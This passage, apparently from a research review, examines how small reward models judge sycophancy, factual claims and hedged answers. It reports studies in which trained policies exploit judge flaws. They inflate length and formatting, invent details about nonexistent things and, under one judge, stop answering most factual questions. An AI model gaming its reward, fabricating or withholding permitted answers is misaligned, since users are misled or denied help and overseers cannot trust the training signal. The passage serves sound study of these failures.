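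A tiny judge is unlikely to learn the annotators' preferences perfectly. Shapira and colleagues also derive a limit on how far its prediction errors can move the tilt. If all the preference probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, an average error of 5 percentage points can shift the tilt by up to 0.05 / (0.1 × 0.9) = 0.56. A shift that large could cancel out the influence of annotators who prefer the correction 64% of the time. A judge might therefore acquire a positive tilt even if its annotators dislike false agreement. For example, it could learn from conversations in which the user is right that agreement is usually good, then fail to notice when the user is wrong.

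Annotators may favour agreement because it seems supportive, or because they share the user's mistaken belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. PRISM and Community Alignment both collect ratings this way, yet the 1B judges trained on them gave little credit for accepting the user's framing. This is only weak evidence against the conjecture, because no comparison was made with judges trained on ratings from people who hadn't written the prompts.

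To measure how common reward tilt is, Shapira and colleagues added user pressure to factual questions. In some prompts the user suggests an answer, and in others the user challenges the model's previous answer by asking whether it is sure. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to be accurate. The tilt was positive on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, and slightly more often when the user challenged an earlier answer.

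The share of prompts with a positive tilt was similar for the 0.4B DeBERTa judge, a 3B judge and a 7B judge, which suggests that choosing a larger public judge doesn't guarantee a lower share. The three judges come from different developers and have different training data, so this doesn't contradict the large difference between Fein and colleagues' two Qwen3 judges. A judge that scored agreement and correction at random would have a positive tilt on about half of the prompts. All three had one on fewer than half, so they favoured correction more often than not.

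These figures may partly reflect style, because the two sets of instructions probably produced different tones as well as different claims. Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or intensity of sentiment, and they caution that the judges may be rewarding an encouraging manner rather than agreement itself.

Length could bias the result in the opposite direction. In their example about muscle turning into fat, the correction has 44 words and the agreeing answer has 33. If corrections are usually longer, DeBERTa's preference for long answers could make it look less sycophantic than it is. This might be why DeBERTa favours corrections here but shows no discernment in Fein and colleagues' test, where the answers are single short sentences.

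Shapira and colleagues also found that best-of-n selection increased agreement on prompts with a positive tilt and reduced it on prompts with a negative one. This supports their account of amplification but doesn't show what the judge is rewarding. If agreeing answers tend to sound more encouraging, a judge that rewards only encouragement will also select them.

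## Can it tell truth from fluent error, and honest doubt from false confidence?

A factual error, unlike a difference in length or formatting, may not show in the form of an answer. "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and "Sydney is the capital of Australia" have the same length, grammar and tone. A judge can reliably prefer the true sentence only if it has learned the fact, can derive it from other information, or has a document that gives the answer.

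Capable models still make fluent errors, even when given the right information. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026), a report on an automated fact-checker, cites a test in which models summarise a document. In October 2026, the test measured hallucination rates from 6.5% to 19.2% for the latest models of four leading developers.

### What a judge has learned

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tests a judge's knowledge while giving it few stylistic cues. Its questions come from MMLU-Pro, a collection of college-level exam questions in 14 disciplines. The researchers had GPT-4o answer each question several times, kept the questions it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, and paired a right answer with a wrong one. One model wrote both answers, so their style is similar, and the wrong answer is usually plausible. The researchers also removed answers that an automatic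 checker had rejected only for their format, since a judge could have used the format as a cue.

These are the results of Liu, Zeng and colleagues on the 154 knowledge pairs. The last column corrects for guessing in the same way as before, but with two candidates instead of four, so k = (score − 50) / 50:

| Judge | Correct, % | Corrected for guessing, % |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6B | 62.3 | 25 |
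| Qwen3, 1.7B | 66.9 | 34 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 66.9 | 34 |
| Qwen3, 8B | 70.1 | 40 |
| Llama, 1B | 61.0 | 22 |
| Llama, 3B | 64.3 | 29 |
| Llama, 8B | 76.6 | 53 |

The 0.6B judge is right on 96 pairs, compared with 77 expected from guessing, so it picks up something about correctness. But a judge that recognised the right answer in a quarter of the pairs and guessed on the rest would do as well. The 8B Qwen3 judge is right on only 12 more pairs, and luck could explain much of that lead, since each score has a standard error of almost 4 percentage points. The gap is similar on PPE Correctness, a benchmark that combines questions on knowledge, mathematics, code and following instructions, where the 0.6B judge scores 68.3% and the 8B judge 75.1%. It is much larger on the factuality section of RewardBench 2, where they score 58.2% and 79.8%.

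The category also tests more than memory, because many of the physics and chemistry questions in MMLU-Pro require a calculation. The small Qwen3 judges are relatively good at mathematics, so they might do worse on pairs that depend only on remembering a fact.

GPT-4o is many times larger than the 0.6B judge but scores lower on the same knowledge pairs, at 50.6%. The comparison is unfair to GPT-4o for two reasons. Tan and colleagues show each pair to a generative judge in both orders and count inconsistent verdicts as wrong, so independent guesses would score 25% instead of 50%. The pairs also come from questions that GPT-4o answered inconsistently.

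A small judge can store fewer facts than a large one. In controlled experiments, *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) found that a language model can store up to about two bits of factual knowledge per parameter. By that estimate, a 0.6B model can store at most 150 megabytes. Training can affect which facts it stores, and Liu, Zeng and colleagues suggest that their judges' high factuality scores come partly from information in the preference pairs.

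Best-of-n selection requires more knowledge, because a larger set of candidates contains more plausible wrong answers. Liu, Zeng and colleagues tested it on five sets of questions. More candidates helped every judge in the series on every set, except for the 1.7B judge on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The 0.6B judge improved on GPQA, so the exception may be noise.

Larger judges can be very good at recognising bad content when style is held equal. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, used 799 pairs of answers on subjects such as medicine, finance and law, with one answer in each pair giving sound advice and the other giving plausible but harmful advice. A language model wrote the two answers in separate passes, matched for length and hedging. The 8B Skywork Llama judge preferred the sound advice every time. However, harmful advice may be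 easier to spot than a wrong exam answer, and the study did not test a tiny judge.

The same study shows that this ability can be fragile. Puri and Prakash trained a copy of the judge on 1,000 pairs of sound medical answers, marking the more polite answer in each pair as better. The copy then preferred the harmful advice in 9.5% of the 799 pairs, although nothing in its training had favoured harmful content.

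### Finding a wrong step

Detecting some errors requires no stored facts. For example, a judge that can multiply can tell that 17 × 24 is not 418. In a long solution, though, the judge has to follow the reasoning from line to line, and one wrong step may be surrounded by correct ones.

ProcessBench directly tests whether a judge can detect errors in reasoning. The judge reads a mathematics problem and a step-by-step solution, then either identifies the earliest error or concludes that every step is correct (*Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, 2026). Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on correct ones. A judge that approved every solution would score zero, because it would never find an error.

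The usual judges for this task are process reward models, which score every step instead of only the whole answer. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) gives F1 scores for one with 1.5 billion parameters, Skywork-PRM-1.5B. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *GPRM*, list its 7B sibling and a 4B judge of their own:

| Problems | Skywork-PRM, 1.5B | Skywork-PRM, 7B | GPRM, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
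| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 59.0 | 70.8 | 73.1 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 48.0 | 53.6 | 77.5 |
| OlympiadBench | 19.3 | 22.9 | 71.5 |
| Omni-MATH | 19.2 | 21.0 | 75.1 |
| Average | 36.4 | 42.1 | 74.3 |

The 1.5B judge is moderately useful on school mathematics and close to useless on olympiad problems. The 7B judge is not much better on olympiad problems. On Omni-MATH, it finds the first error in 14.0% of flawed solutions and approves 41.9% of correct ones, for a harmonic mean of 21.0%.

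Choosing between two solutions is easier than finding the error in one. The 0.6B Qwen3 judge picked the right solution in 79% of the school mathematics pairs from Fein and colleagues, but a judge can sometimes choose correctly just because the other solution's final answer is implausible. Good results on pairs therefore don't show that a judge can check a proof or find the mistake in a student's calculation.

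GPRM has fewer parameters than the 7B judge, so size alone doesn't explain its advantage. It writes an analysis of each step before giving a verdict, and its input includes its earlier verdicts and the later steps. Later steps help because a sensible detour can look like a mistake until the solution uses it. In one comparison by Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, a judge without access to later steps flagged the wrong step in 37.6% of cases. With access, the rate fell to 15.7%.

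Increasing GPRM from 4B to 14B raises its average only from 74.3 to 75.8. The Skywork judges and GPRM also differ in base model and training data, so we can't tell from the table how much each difference contributed. The differences in score are smaller on PRMBench, which tests for a wider range of flaws in reasoning. There, the 1.5B Skywork judge scores 61.1, the 7B one 65.1 and the 4B GPRM 73.9. The smallest GPRM has 4 billion parameters, so it's uncertain whether a tiny judge could learn the same method.

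### Checking a claim against a document

A third kind of judge receives a document along with the claim and decides whether the document supports it. It only has to compare the two texts, so it needs no prior knowledge of the subject. The main benchmark is LLM-AggreFact, which has 29,320 human-labelled test claims from 11 collections. It scores judges by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported claims that a judge accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects, so a judge that always gives the same verdict scores 50%.

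MiniCheck, released in 2024, showed that a small model trained on synthetic examples could match GPT-4 at this task. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) tested a version of MiniCheck built on Flan-T5-large, which has about 770 million parameters, on roughly 3,000 claims from biographies. It was right on 83.1% of them. GPT-4o, one of the leading models of 2024, was right on 84.3%, and an 11B model from the Flan-T5 family was right on 80.3%. Calling every claim true would have scored 57.4%.

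In *ThinknCheck*, Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026) trained a 1B model to write a short rationale before its verdict. The model scored 78.1% on LLM-AggreFact, ahead of the 7B version of MiniCheck at 77.4% and GPT-4 at 75.3%. But its training examples came from the benchmark's development set, so it had seen similar documents and labels. GPT-4 had no training for the task, and MiniCheck learned from synthetic examples.

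When Rao and colleagues trained the same 1B model to give only a verdict, it scored 57.5%. They conclude that written reasoning is essential, but other results suggest this is too broad. AlignScore, a 355-million-parameter checker that writes no rationale, scores 70.4% on the same benchmark, and the small MiniCheck doesn't write one either. The low score may reflect this way of training a chat model more than what tiny judges need.

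The results on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, are also odd. The verdict-only model has a balanced accuracy of 21.7%, far below the 50% that a constant answer would get, so it must have reversed many verdicts or failed to give readable ones. The 7B MiniCheck scores exactly 50.0%, as it would if it gave every claim the same verdict. The model that writes rationales scores 64.7%, but its lead may partly reflect faults in how the other two ran.

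Even with a document to check against, a judge can rely on surface cues. A common error of the 1B model was to accept a claim because it reused the document's wording. Rao and colleagues tried reinforcement learning with a simple reward for correct verdicts in the right format, but this made the error more common, and accuracy fell from 78.1% to 74.2%. These errors tended to come with very short rationales, and excessive caution with very long ones.

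Calculation is also difficult. Rao and colleagues turned school mathematics problems into documents, each paired with one claim giving the right result and one giving a plausible wrong result. The document contained all the information needed, but the judge had to do the arithmetic. The 1B model judged 52.2% of the claims correctly and the 7B MiniCheck 51.3%, compared with 50% for guessing.

A version of the 1B model trained on additional examples, including 398 of these 2,634 claims, scored 61.0%. If the test also included those 398, memorising them would by itself raise the score from 52.2% to about 59%.

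Larger checkers are only slightly better on the benchmark as a whole. Hobbs and Hinson list a 27B model as the best published single model in November 2026. It scores 79.5%, and a 9B model from the same developer scores 77.8%. On ExpertQA, one of the 11 collections, the six best single models all score between 59.0% and 60.6%, so some claims are hard for checkers of any current size or have unreliable labels.

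Balanced accuracy also doesn't show how many errors a checker lets through. Two commercial models that Hobbs and Hinson tested each accepted about 89% of supported claims and caught about 67% of unsupported ones, a false-positive rate of 33%. If 100 of 1,000 claims were unsupported, such a checker would accept 801 supported claims and 33 unsupported ones, so the share of unsupported claims would fall from 10% of the original set to 4% of those accepted. It would also flag 166 claims, 99 of them wrongly.

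Checkers can do worse in an unfamiliar field. *FISCAL* (2025) reports that the 7B MiniCheck was right on 69.2% of claims in one financial dataset and 58.6% in another. Training it on synthetic financial claims raised these figures to 75.6% and 62.6% without adding parameters.

### Do reward models use the evidence they receive?

Training forces a fact-checking model to use the document. Without that training, an ordinary reward model may give an answer about the same score whether or not the document supports it.

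Coman and colleagues tested this on RAG-RewardBench, a benchmark for judging answers based on retrieved documents. When they removed the documents, the accuracy of four ordinary reward models with 7 to 27 billion parameters fell by only 3 to 5 points. This may be partly because the benchmark's documents are often unhelpful. Even the researchers' own judges, which had learned to use documents, did better on this benchmark without them.

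ContextualJudgeBench gives clearer results. Its faithfulness pairs ask which of two answers makes only statements that the documents support:

| Judge | Question answering, % | Summarisation, % |
|---|---|---|
| InternLM2, 7B | 71.2 | 67.6 |
| Skywork Llama, 8B | 72.8 | 62.8 |
| Skywork Gemma, 27B | 76.8 | 61.2 |
| RAGferee Qwen, 7B | 85.2 | 66.8 |
| RAGferee Mistral, 12B | 82.8 | 68.8 |
| RAGferee Qwen, 14B | 86.8 | 70.8 |
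| RAGferee Mistral, 24B | 87.2 | 75.6 |

In question answering, a 7B judge trained on 4,000 suitable pairs scores more than 8 points higher than a 27B judge, and further increases in size add little. In summarisation, the same training gives the 7B judge no advantage over InternLM2, and the 24B judge leads it by 8.8 points. A summary contains many statements, any of which may combine information from several places, so a larger judge may be better at keeping track of them. The training pairs also came from question answering, which probably limits their value for summaries.

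### Is the limit knowledge or size?

These results suggest that tiny judges fail on facts mainly because they lack the relevant knowledge, and that size matters mostly because larger models have learned more. Two comparisons support this view. MiniCheck, a small model, nearly matches GPT-4o when it has the relevant text. On JudgeBench, two 8B judges trained on the same preference pairs differ by 6.5 points on knowledge, with the Llama judge ahead of the Qwen3 one. That gap is almost as large as the one between the 8B and 0.6B Qwen3 judges.

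Search can supply some of the missing knowledge. *ClaimCheck* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2025) describes a system in which a 4B model plans web searches, summarises the results, searches again if necessary and then gives a verdict. The system correctly judged 76.4% of the real-world claims in AVeriTeC, more than earlier systems built on a 70B Llama model and GPT-4o. Those systems used fixed collections of documents, so live search and the system's design may account for much of the difference. A web search might also turn up a published fact-check of the same claim.

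The arithmetic claims are the clearest counterexample. Both the 1B and 7B checkers perform close to chance on them, even when given all the facts. Neither a lack of knowledge nor small size explains this well, because the 0.6B Qwen3 judge does much better than chance at choosing between worked solutions to similar problems. The checkers learned in training to compare wording, but these claims require a calculation. Summarisation is a different kind of exception, because size seems to matter there even when the judge has the documents.

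A fair test would score the same claims with and without documents, using judges of several sizes trained in the same way. If documents closed most of the gap between small and large judges, lack of knowledge would be the small judges' main limit. Existing experiments change the task, the training data and the judge together, so they support this conclusion only for simple cases, where a single passage states the answer. Even then, something else has to find the passage, and the judge will approve a false claim if the passage is wrong.

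### What a judge can see of honesty

An honest response conveys what the model believes and how sure it is, whether or not the belief is accurate. A model that repeats a common misconception may therefore be honest but wrong. If a model invents a date that happens to be right, its answer is accurate but still misleads the user by presenting a guess as knowledge.

A judge that reads only the text can't observe belief:

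| Visible in the text | Not visible |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, but I think" | Whether the model was actually in doubt |
| A stated confidence level | How probable the model considered its answer |
| "I couldn't find this in the documents" | Whether it looked for the information |
| A source or a line of reasoning | Whether the answer was based on it |

Suppose two policies both write "The bridge opened in 1932". One has learned this date, and the other has learned 1934 but gives the wrong date on purpose. The text is identical, so a reward model must give both answers the same score. A larger judge would have the same problem, because its input doesn't include which date each policy learned.

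A judge can assess whether the confidence an answer expresses matches its correctness. This is a useful substitute for assessing honesty, because models that express doubt mainly when they are wrong help users decide what to trust. But the earlier difficulty applies here too, since a judge can't determine whether doubt is warranted without determining whether the answer is right.

### How judges score hedged answers

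Fein and colleagues set out how a judge that can answer the question should rank four kinds of response:

1. A correct answer, stated directly.
2. A correct answer with a hedge.
3. A wrong answer with a hedge.
4. A wrong answer, stated directly.

The order puts correct answers above wrong ones. Direct answers rank higher among the correct ones, and hedged answers rank higher among the wrong ones because hedging warns the user that the answer may be wrong.

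To test this, the researchers compared "The answer is" followed by an option with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" followed by the same option. The questions came from the same four sets as in their sycophancy test, and the table gives simple averages over the four. The third column adds the reported fall in accuracy to the fourth:

| Judge | Prefers hedged wrong to direct wrong, % | Prefers direct right to direct wrong, % | Prefers hedged right to direct wrong, % | Fall, points |
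|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, 0.4B | 33.6 | 49.5 | 40.1 | 9.4 |
| Skywork Qwen3, 0.6B | 5.3 | 58.7 | 28.1 | 30.6 |
| Skywork Qwen3, 8B | 12.5 | 76.2 | 53.1 | 23.1 |
| Skywork Llama, 8B | 5.4 | 72.8 | 45.7 | 27.1 |
| AllenAI Llama, 8B | 26.3 | 74.7 | 52.1 | 22.6 |

All five judges prefer the direct wrong answer to the hedged wrong one, except on general knowledge, where the AllenAI judge favours the hedge 62.6% of the time. The 0.6B judge prefers the direct wrong answer in about 95% of cases, although the ideal order puts that answer last, just below the hedged wrong one.

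Hedging a correct answer lowers the judges' average accuracy by 22.6 percentage points, from about 66% to 44%, a relative drop of roughly a third. Fein and colleagues report the drop as 22.6% in their main text, but their figures for individual judges are in percentage points and average 22.6.

Hedging the correct answer lowers the 0.6B judge's accuracy the most, from 59% when both answers are direct to 28%. If one policy hedged a right answer and another asserted a wrong one, this judge would usually favour the second. DeBERTa's accuracy falls the least, but only because it performs at chance to begin with.

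The test uses a single hedge, which also makes the answer longer. The newer judges mark down padded solutions, so they may partly be reacting to the extra words. Testing a preface of the same length that expresses no doubt would separate the effect of doubt from the effect of length.

### Isn't it reasonable to prefer a direct answer?

A judge should rank the direct version of a correct answer above the hedged version, because the hedge makes the answer less useful. Preferring directness is therefore a fault only when the judge has good reason to doubt the answer.

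A short calculation shows how much doubt is enough. Let p be the probability, as the judge estimates it, that the answer is right. Let a be the value that a hedge removes from a right answer, and b the harm that it prevents when the answer is wrong. The direct version is better on average if p × a > (1 − p) × b, or:

p > b / (a + b)

If a confident error and a needless hedge do equal harm, the judge should prefer the direct version when the answer is more likely right than wrong. If a confident error does four times as much harm, as it might in medical advice, the judge should prefer the direct version only when the answer has more than an 80% chance of being right. A judge guessing among four options would put that chance at 25% and should prefer the hedge in both cases.

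The judges' scores barely follow this rule. Fein and colleagues separated the questions whose answers each judge ranked correctly from those it got wrong, then compared its scores for direct and hedged versions of the right answer. When the 0.6B judge had ranked the answers correctly, it scored the direct version higher 97.5% to 100% of the time, depending on the set of questions. When it had scored a wrong answer above the right one, it still scored the direct version higher 82.3% to 99.4% of the time, though it had little basis for rewarding confidence in the right answer.

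Even the small difference between those ranges may not reflect self-knowledge. When a judge ranks a question correctly, the direct right answer has often just happened to get a high score, which also helps it beat the hedged version. DeBERTa can't tell right answers from wrong ones, yet its preference for directness still falls by 14 to 17 points between the two groups.

A stronger defence of the judges is that a hedge is evidence that an answer may be wrong. Suppose a policy's direct answers are right 80% of the time and its hedged answers 50% of the time. A judge that can't assess the content would predict correctness best by scoring hedged answers lower. Because it scores each answer separately, it would also score the hedged version of a wrong answer below the direct version, though both are equally wrong.

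Preferring direct answers to hedged ones can be sensible when a judge ranks answers from a fixed policy. But if the judge's score is used as a reward, the policy can raise it by removing hedges, without making its answers any more likely to be right. Once the policy does this often, directness no longer predicts correctness, and the judge no longer has a good reason to prefer direct answers.

### Does the judge reward confidence when it is right?

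Fein and colleagues also tested stated confidence levels. They added low, medium and high confidence labels in turn to the correct answer to each question and recorded which label the judge scored highest. They then measured the rank correlation between that label and whether the judge had originally scored the correct answer above all the others. A well-calibrated judge would favour high confidence on questions it had got right and lower confidence on the rest.

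The correlations were 0.001 for DeBERTa, 0.068 for the 0.6B Qwen3 judge, 0.182 for the 8B Qwen3 judge, 0.271 for the AllenAI judge and 0.350 for the 8B Skywork Llama judge. Each uncertainty is less than 0.01, so the 0.6B judge's correlation is real, but it accounts for less than 0.5% of the variation in ranks. Even the highest correlation accounts for only about 12%.

A low correlation can have two causes. The judge may be unable to tell which questions it can answer, or it may favour high confidence so consistently that its ability hardly affects the result. Suppose a judge answers 60% of questions correctly and labels its confidence "high" 98% of the time and "low" otherwise. Even if every "low" fell on a question it got wrong, the correlation would be below 0.18. The 0.6B judge's strong preference for direct answers suggests that the second cause contributes.

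As with factual knowledge, size explains only part of the difference between judges. The correlation is 0.114 higher for the 8B Qwen3 judge than for the 0.6B Qwen3 judge, and a further 0.168 higher for the 8B Llama judge trained on the same pairs.

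## What does a model learn when a small judge sets its reward?

A judge's bias affects users only through how developers use its scores. Best-of-n sampling can only select from responses the policy already writes, while reinforcement learning trains the policy to write more of whatever scored well, and each round of training starts from the changed policy.

If a policy uses headings in 2% of its answers and the judge always gives those answers the highest score, best-of-16 returns an answer with headings 28% of the time, by the same calculation as for refusals. If training then raises the policy's own rate to 28%, a second round of best-of-16 returns headings 99% of the time. Real training changes the policy in smaller steps, but they compound in the same way.

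Selection also limits how far the distribution of answers can move. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that best-of-n can move it by a KL divergence of at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 4.5 nats for 256 candidates. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, though a KL penalty can slow the movement.

### Which flaws a policy finds

Training can reinforce a behaviour only if the policy sometimes produces it and the judge sometimes rewards it. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested whether the product of these two rates predicts which of a judge's flaws a policy exploits first. They trained a policy with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics, mostly with judges of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters that compared its answer with the correct one. Each training step used 256 responses, so a worthless kind of answer that made up 2% of responses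 would receive about three rewards per step if the judge accepted it 60% of the time. One that made up 0.2% of responses would receive about one reward every two steps, even if the judge accepted it 95% of the time.

The policy exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs, each time starting with the flaw that had the highest product. The flaw that the judge accepted most often came first in only six of those runs. Lyu and colleagues had to plant the worthless answers in the policy's earlier training because the policy almost never produced them naturally (19 times in 174,760 responses). *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests the same explanation for why a 4B policy exploited biases planted in a 27B judge in some settings but not in others. Where it did not, the favoured behaviour may have been too rare for the policy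 to find.

Exploitation also happened only on hard problems. The training algorithm compares eight answers to the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. On an easy problem, the judge accepts most honest attempts, so a trick scores little above the average. On a hard problem, a trick may be the only answer that gets a reward. Lyu and colleagues calculate that an accepted trick pushed the policy about 2.6 times as strongly on hard problems as on easy ones.

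### Length as an early example

Long answers are common enough that a policy easily finds them. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of the reward gained in training came from length alone. The policies and judges were all 7B Llama models, so neither was tiny. On WebGPT, a set of open-ended questions with human preferences, training lengthened the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens.

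The researchers sorted answers by length into 20-token bands and compared the judge's scores before and after training within each band. On WebGPT, the average score rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within bands, so about 2% of the gain came from something other than length. This figure is rough because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the share was 15%. It was 27% on conversations and 53% on technical questions.

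The longer answer had won only 55.7% of the original WebGPT preference pairs, but the trained judge's scores correlated with length at 0.72 among answers to the same prompt. The policy more than doubled the length of its answers.

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the judge with a formula that rewarded answers for approaching a target length. Language models simulating human annotators preferred the resulting policy's WebGPT answers to the starting policy's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the policy trained with the learned judge. Choosing the longest of eight answers from the starting policy gave only 48%, even though those answers were longer (141 tokens on average, against 118 from the policy trained on length). Training for length evidently changed other features of the answers too. The researchers suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy had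 to become more descriptive to reach the target length.

### An experiment with tiny judges

*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed experiment in the tiny range. In economics, rent-seeking means getting income without creating anything of value. The paper uses the term for a policy that gains proxy reward without a matching gain in gold reward.

The policies were Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 1 billion, after ordinary training on conversations. The judges were reward models built on the same two base models. The Qwen judge was more accurate at equal amounts of data, so the researchers trained it on 3,000 preference pairs and the Llama judge on 20,000. The two judges used in reinforcement learning both chose the right answer in 79.8% of held-out pairs, which makes it easier to attribute later differences to what each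 judge favours rather than to its accuracy.

Wang and colleagues calculated the gold reward by averaging the scores of the two 8B Skywork judges, one built on Qwen3 and the other on Llama. These judges also supplied the preferences used to train the tiny judges. The researchers rescaled all scores so that one unit was the standard deviation across the starting policies' answers. They trained each of the four combinations of policy and judge three times, for 600 steps of 512 answers each, or about 307,000 judgments per run. The KL penalty coefficient was 0.005, a tenth of the value Malik and colleagues used.

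The *capture index* measures how much of the proxy gain is unearned:

capture index = 1 − (gain in gold reward / gain in proxy reward)

If proxy reward rises by 2.0 and gold reward by 1.2, the index is 1 − 1.2/2.0 = 0.40, so 40% of the proxy gain is unearned. The index is 0 when gold reward rises as much as proxy reward, 1 when gold reward doesn't change, and above 1 when it falls. These figures are close to the Qwen policy's under the Qwen judge. Its gold reward rose from about 0.5 to 1.67, and its index of 0.41 implies that proxy reward rose by about 2.0.

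| Policy | Judge | Best-of-n at 4 nats | Reinforcement learning at 4 nats | Reinforcement learning, 600 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| Qwen | Llama | 0.28 | −0.14 | 0.43 |
| Llama | Qwen | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Llama | Llama | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.66 |

In three of the four combinations, reinforcement learning did no worse than selection at the same distance from the starting policy. (The negative index means that gold reward rose more than proxy reward.) Reinforcement learning produced more unearned reward because it moved the policies much further, by 112 to 261 nats at step 600. For the Qwen policies, that is roughly 0.1 to 0.3 nats per token, a modest change that adds up over hundreds of tokens.

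The index also doesn't show when the unearned reward builds up. In the first run with a Qwen policy and a Qwen judge, the unearned reward was 0.07 at step 50 and 0.39 at step 600. Gold reward peaked at step 370 and then stayed level, so almost all of the later proxy gain was unearned.

These figures depend on the gold judges, which have their own biases. Both 8B judges prefer direct wrong answers to hedged ones, as Fein and colleagues found, and reward that comes from a fault they share with the tiny judges isn't counted as unearned. Still, some of the improvement was probably real. Two larger Gemma 4 models, from a family unrelated to the policies, compared the Qwen policy's answers before and after training on the Qwen judge's reward, and preferred the trained policy's answers 66.6% of the time.

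### Why quality levelled off instead of collapsing

In the main runs, gold reward never fell more than 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the KL penalty. They report that gold reward fell by 0.067 in one run with a fifth of the usual penalty and by at most 0.007 in runs with stronger penalties. This is weak evidence, because a drop of 0.067 is within the range of the main runs.

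Training without a KL penalty can end much worse. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Haosen Wang (2026) trained a 0.5B policy this way on school mathematics. Under a 1.5B judge, its accuracy on new problems fell from 33% to 9% in 150 steps, while the share of its answers the judge accepted rose from 68% to 100%. Under a 1B judge, accuracy fell to 2%. The policies had learned to write fluent solutions that set the problem up wrongly or contained an arithmetic error.

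The missing penalty can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy stayed level under a 7B judge with the same recipe. The judges were also ordinary chat models with no special training, asked whether an answer was correct without being shown the right one. When such a judge can't solve a problem itself, it rewards a plausible solution, and plausibility may be easier for a weak policy to improve than correctness.

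### Invented details and missing answers

An average over ordinary prompts can miss what a policy has learned. Wang and colleagues therefore asked each policy 300 ordinary factual questions and 300 questions about things that don't exist, such as the provisions of an invented law or the plot of an invented novel. An honest answer to the second kind would say that the policy can't verify the item. A Gemma 4 model with 31 billion parameters labelled the answers. These are the averages for the trained policies, next to the starting points:

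| Policy and judge | Factual questions answered correctly, % | Factual questions left unanswered, % | Details invented about nonexistent things, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before training | 41 | 10 | 83 |
| Llama, before training | 35 | 21 | 95 |
| Qwen, Qwen judge | 35 | 10 | 97 |
| Llama, Qwen judge | 30 | 10 | 100 |
| Qwen, Llama judge | 21 | 67 | 17 |
| Llama, Llama judge | 2 | 98 | 30 |

The policies trained with the Qwen judge invented details in 97% to 100% of cases. Before training, they already did so in 83% and 95% of cases, so training removed most of the remaining honest answers, but the judge didn't teach the policies to fabricate.

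The Llama judge had a larger effect in the opposite direction. Policies trained with it stopped answering most factual questions and typically explained how to look up the answer instead. They invented far less but became much less useful. The Llama policy trained with this judge left 98% of the factual questions unanswered, although it had answered 35% correctly before training.

The Qwen policy was more selective. Before training, it answered 90% of the questions, and 46% of its answers were right. After training with the Llama judge, it answered 33%, and 64% of its answers were right. Training removed more wrong answers than right ones, but it also removed half of the right ones.

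The average gold reward does not reflect any of this. For the Llama policy and Llama judge, the capture index of 0.66 means that gold reward improved about a third as much as proxy reward, even though correct answers almost disappeared during the same training. The prompts used for training and for the gold average rarely included questions about nonexistent things, so Wang and colleagues ran the separate tests.

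### Do the judges' scores explain the behaviour?

The researchers think each policy learned what its judge rewarded. On the starting policies' answers, the Qwen judge scored invented details 0.46 and 0.73 standard deviations higher than honest uncertainty, while the gold judges scored them 0.80 to 1.12 lower. The Llama judge scored the two kinds of answer equally when the Qwen policy wrote them before training, but scored that policy's invented details 0.47 to 0.59 lower after training.

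The account fits less well for the Llama policy and Llama judge. Before training, this judge scored the policy's invented details 0.56 higher than its honest uncertainty, which should have encouraged invention. Yet the share of invented details fell from 95% to 30%. One possible reason is that the 0.56 difference is a poor estimate, because the policy gave at most about 15 honest answers in the 300 tests. Another is that advice on looking up the answer scored higher than either invention or a plain admission of doubt. Measuring a judge's preferences on a policy's first answers can miss the behaviour that scores best during training.

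### How much of the unearned reward comes from form?

Wang and colleagues looked for other behaviours that raised the proxy reward without improving the gold reward. They collected 228 pairs of answers with nearly equal gold scores but very different proxy scores, and used a Gemma model to describe how the answers in each pair differed. The answers with higher proxy scores tended to have more structured formatting, bullet points, concluding summaries, lists of outside resources and disclaimers.

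The researchers then wrote simple programs that each removed one such feature and left the remaining wording untouched. If removing the headings and bullets from an answer lowers its proxy score by 0.5 and its gold score by 0.2, the formatting carried 0.3 units of unearned reward. They estimated the effect of length separately, by comparing answers of different lengths from repeated training runs. The shares below are percentages of the total growth in unearned reward:

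| Policy | Judge | Formatting | All removable features together | Length | Final average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 35 | 30 | 22 | 420 |
| Llama | Qwen | 8 | 12 | 14 | 308 |
| Qwen | Llama | 4 or less | 6 | 30 | 847 |
| Llama | Llama | 4 or less | 9 | 22 | 553 |

The answers averaged about 220 tokens at the start. Under the Llama judge, formatting accounted for little of the unearned reward and lists of resources accounted for about 5%, which is consistent with the same policies' tendency to tell users where to look. Removing concluding summaries increased the unearned reward in the first row because the gold judges gave more credit for them than the Qwen judge did. This is part of the reason the combined figure in that row is smaller than the figure for formatting alone.

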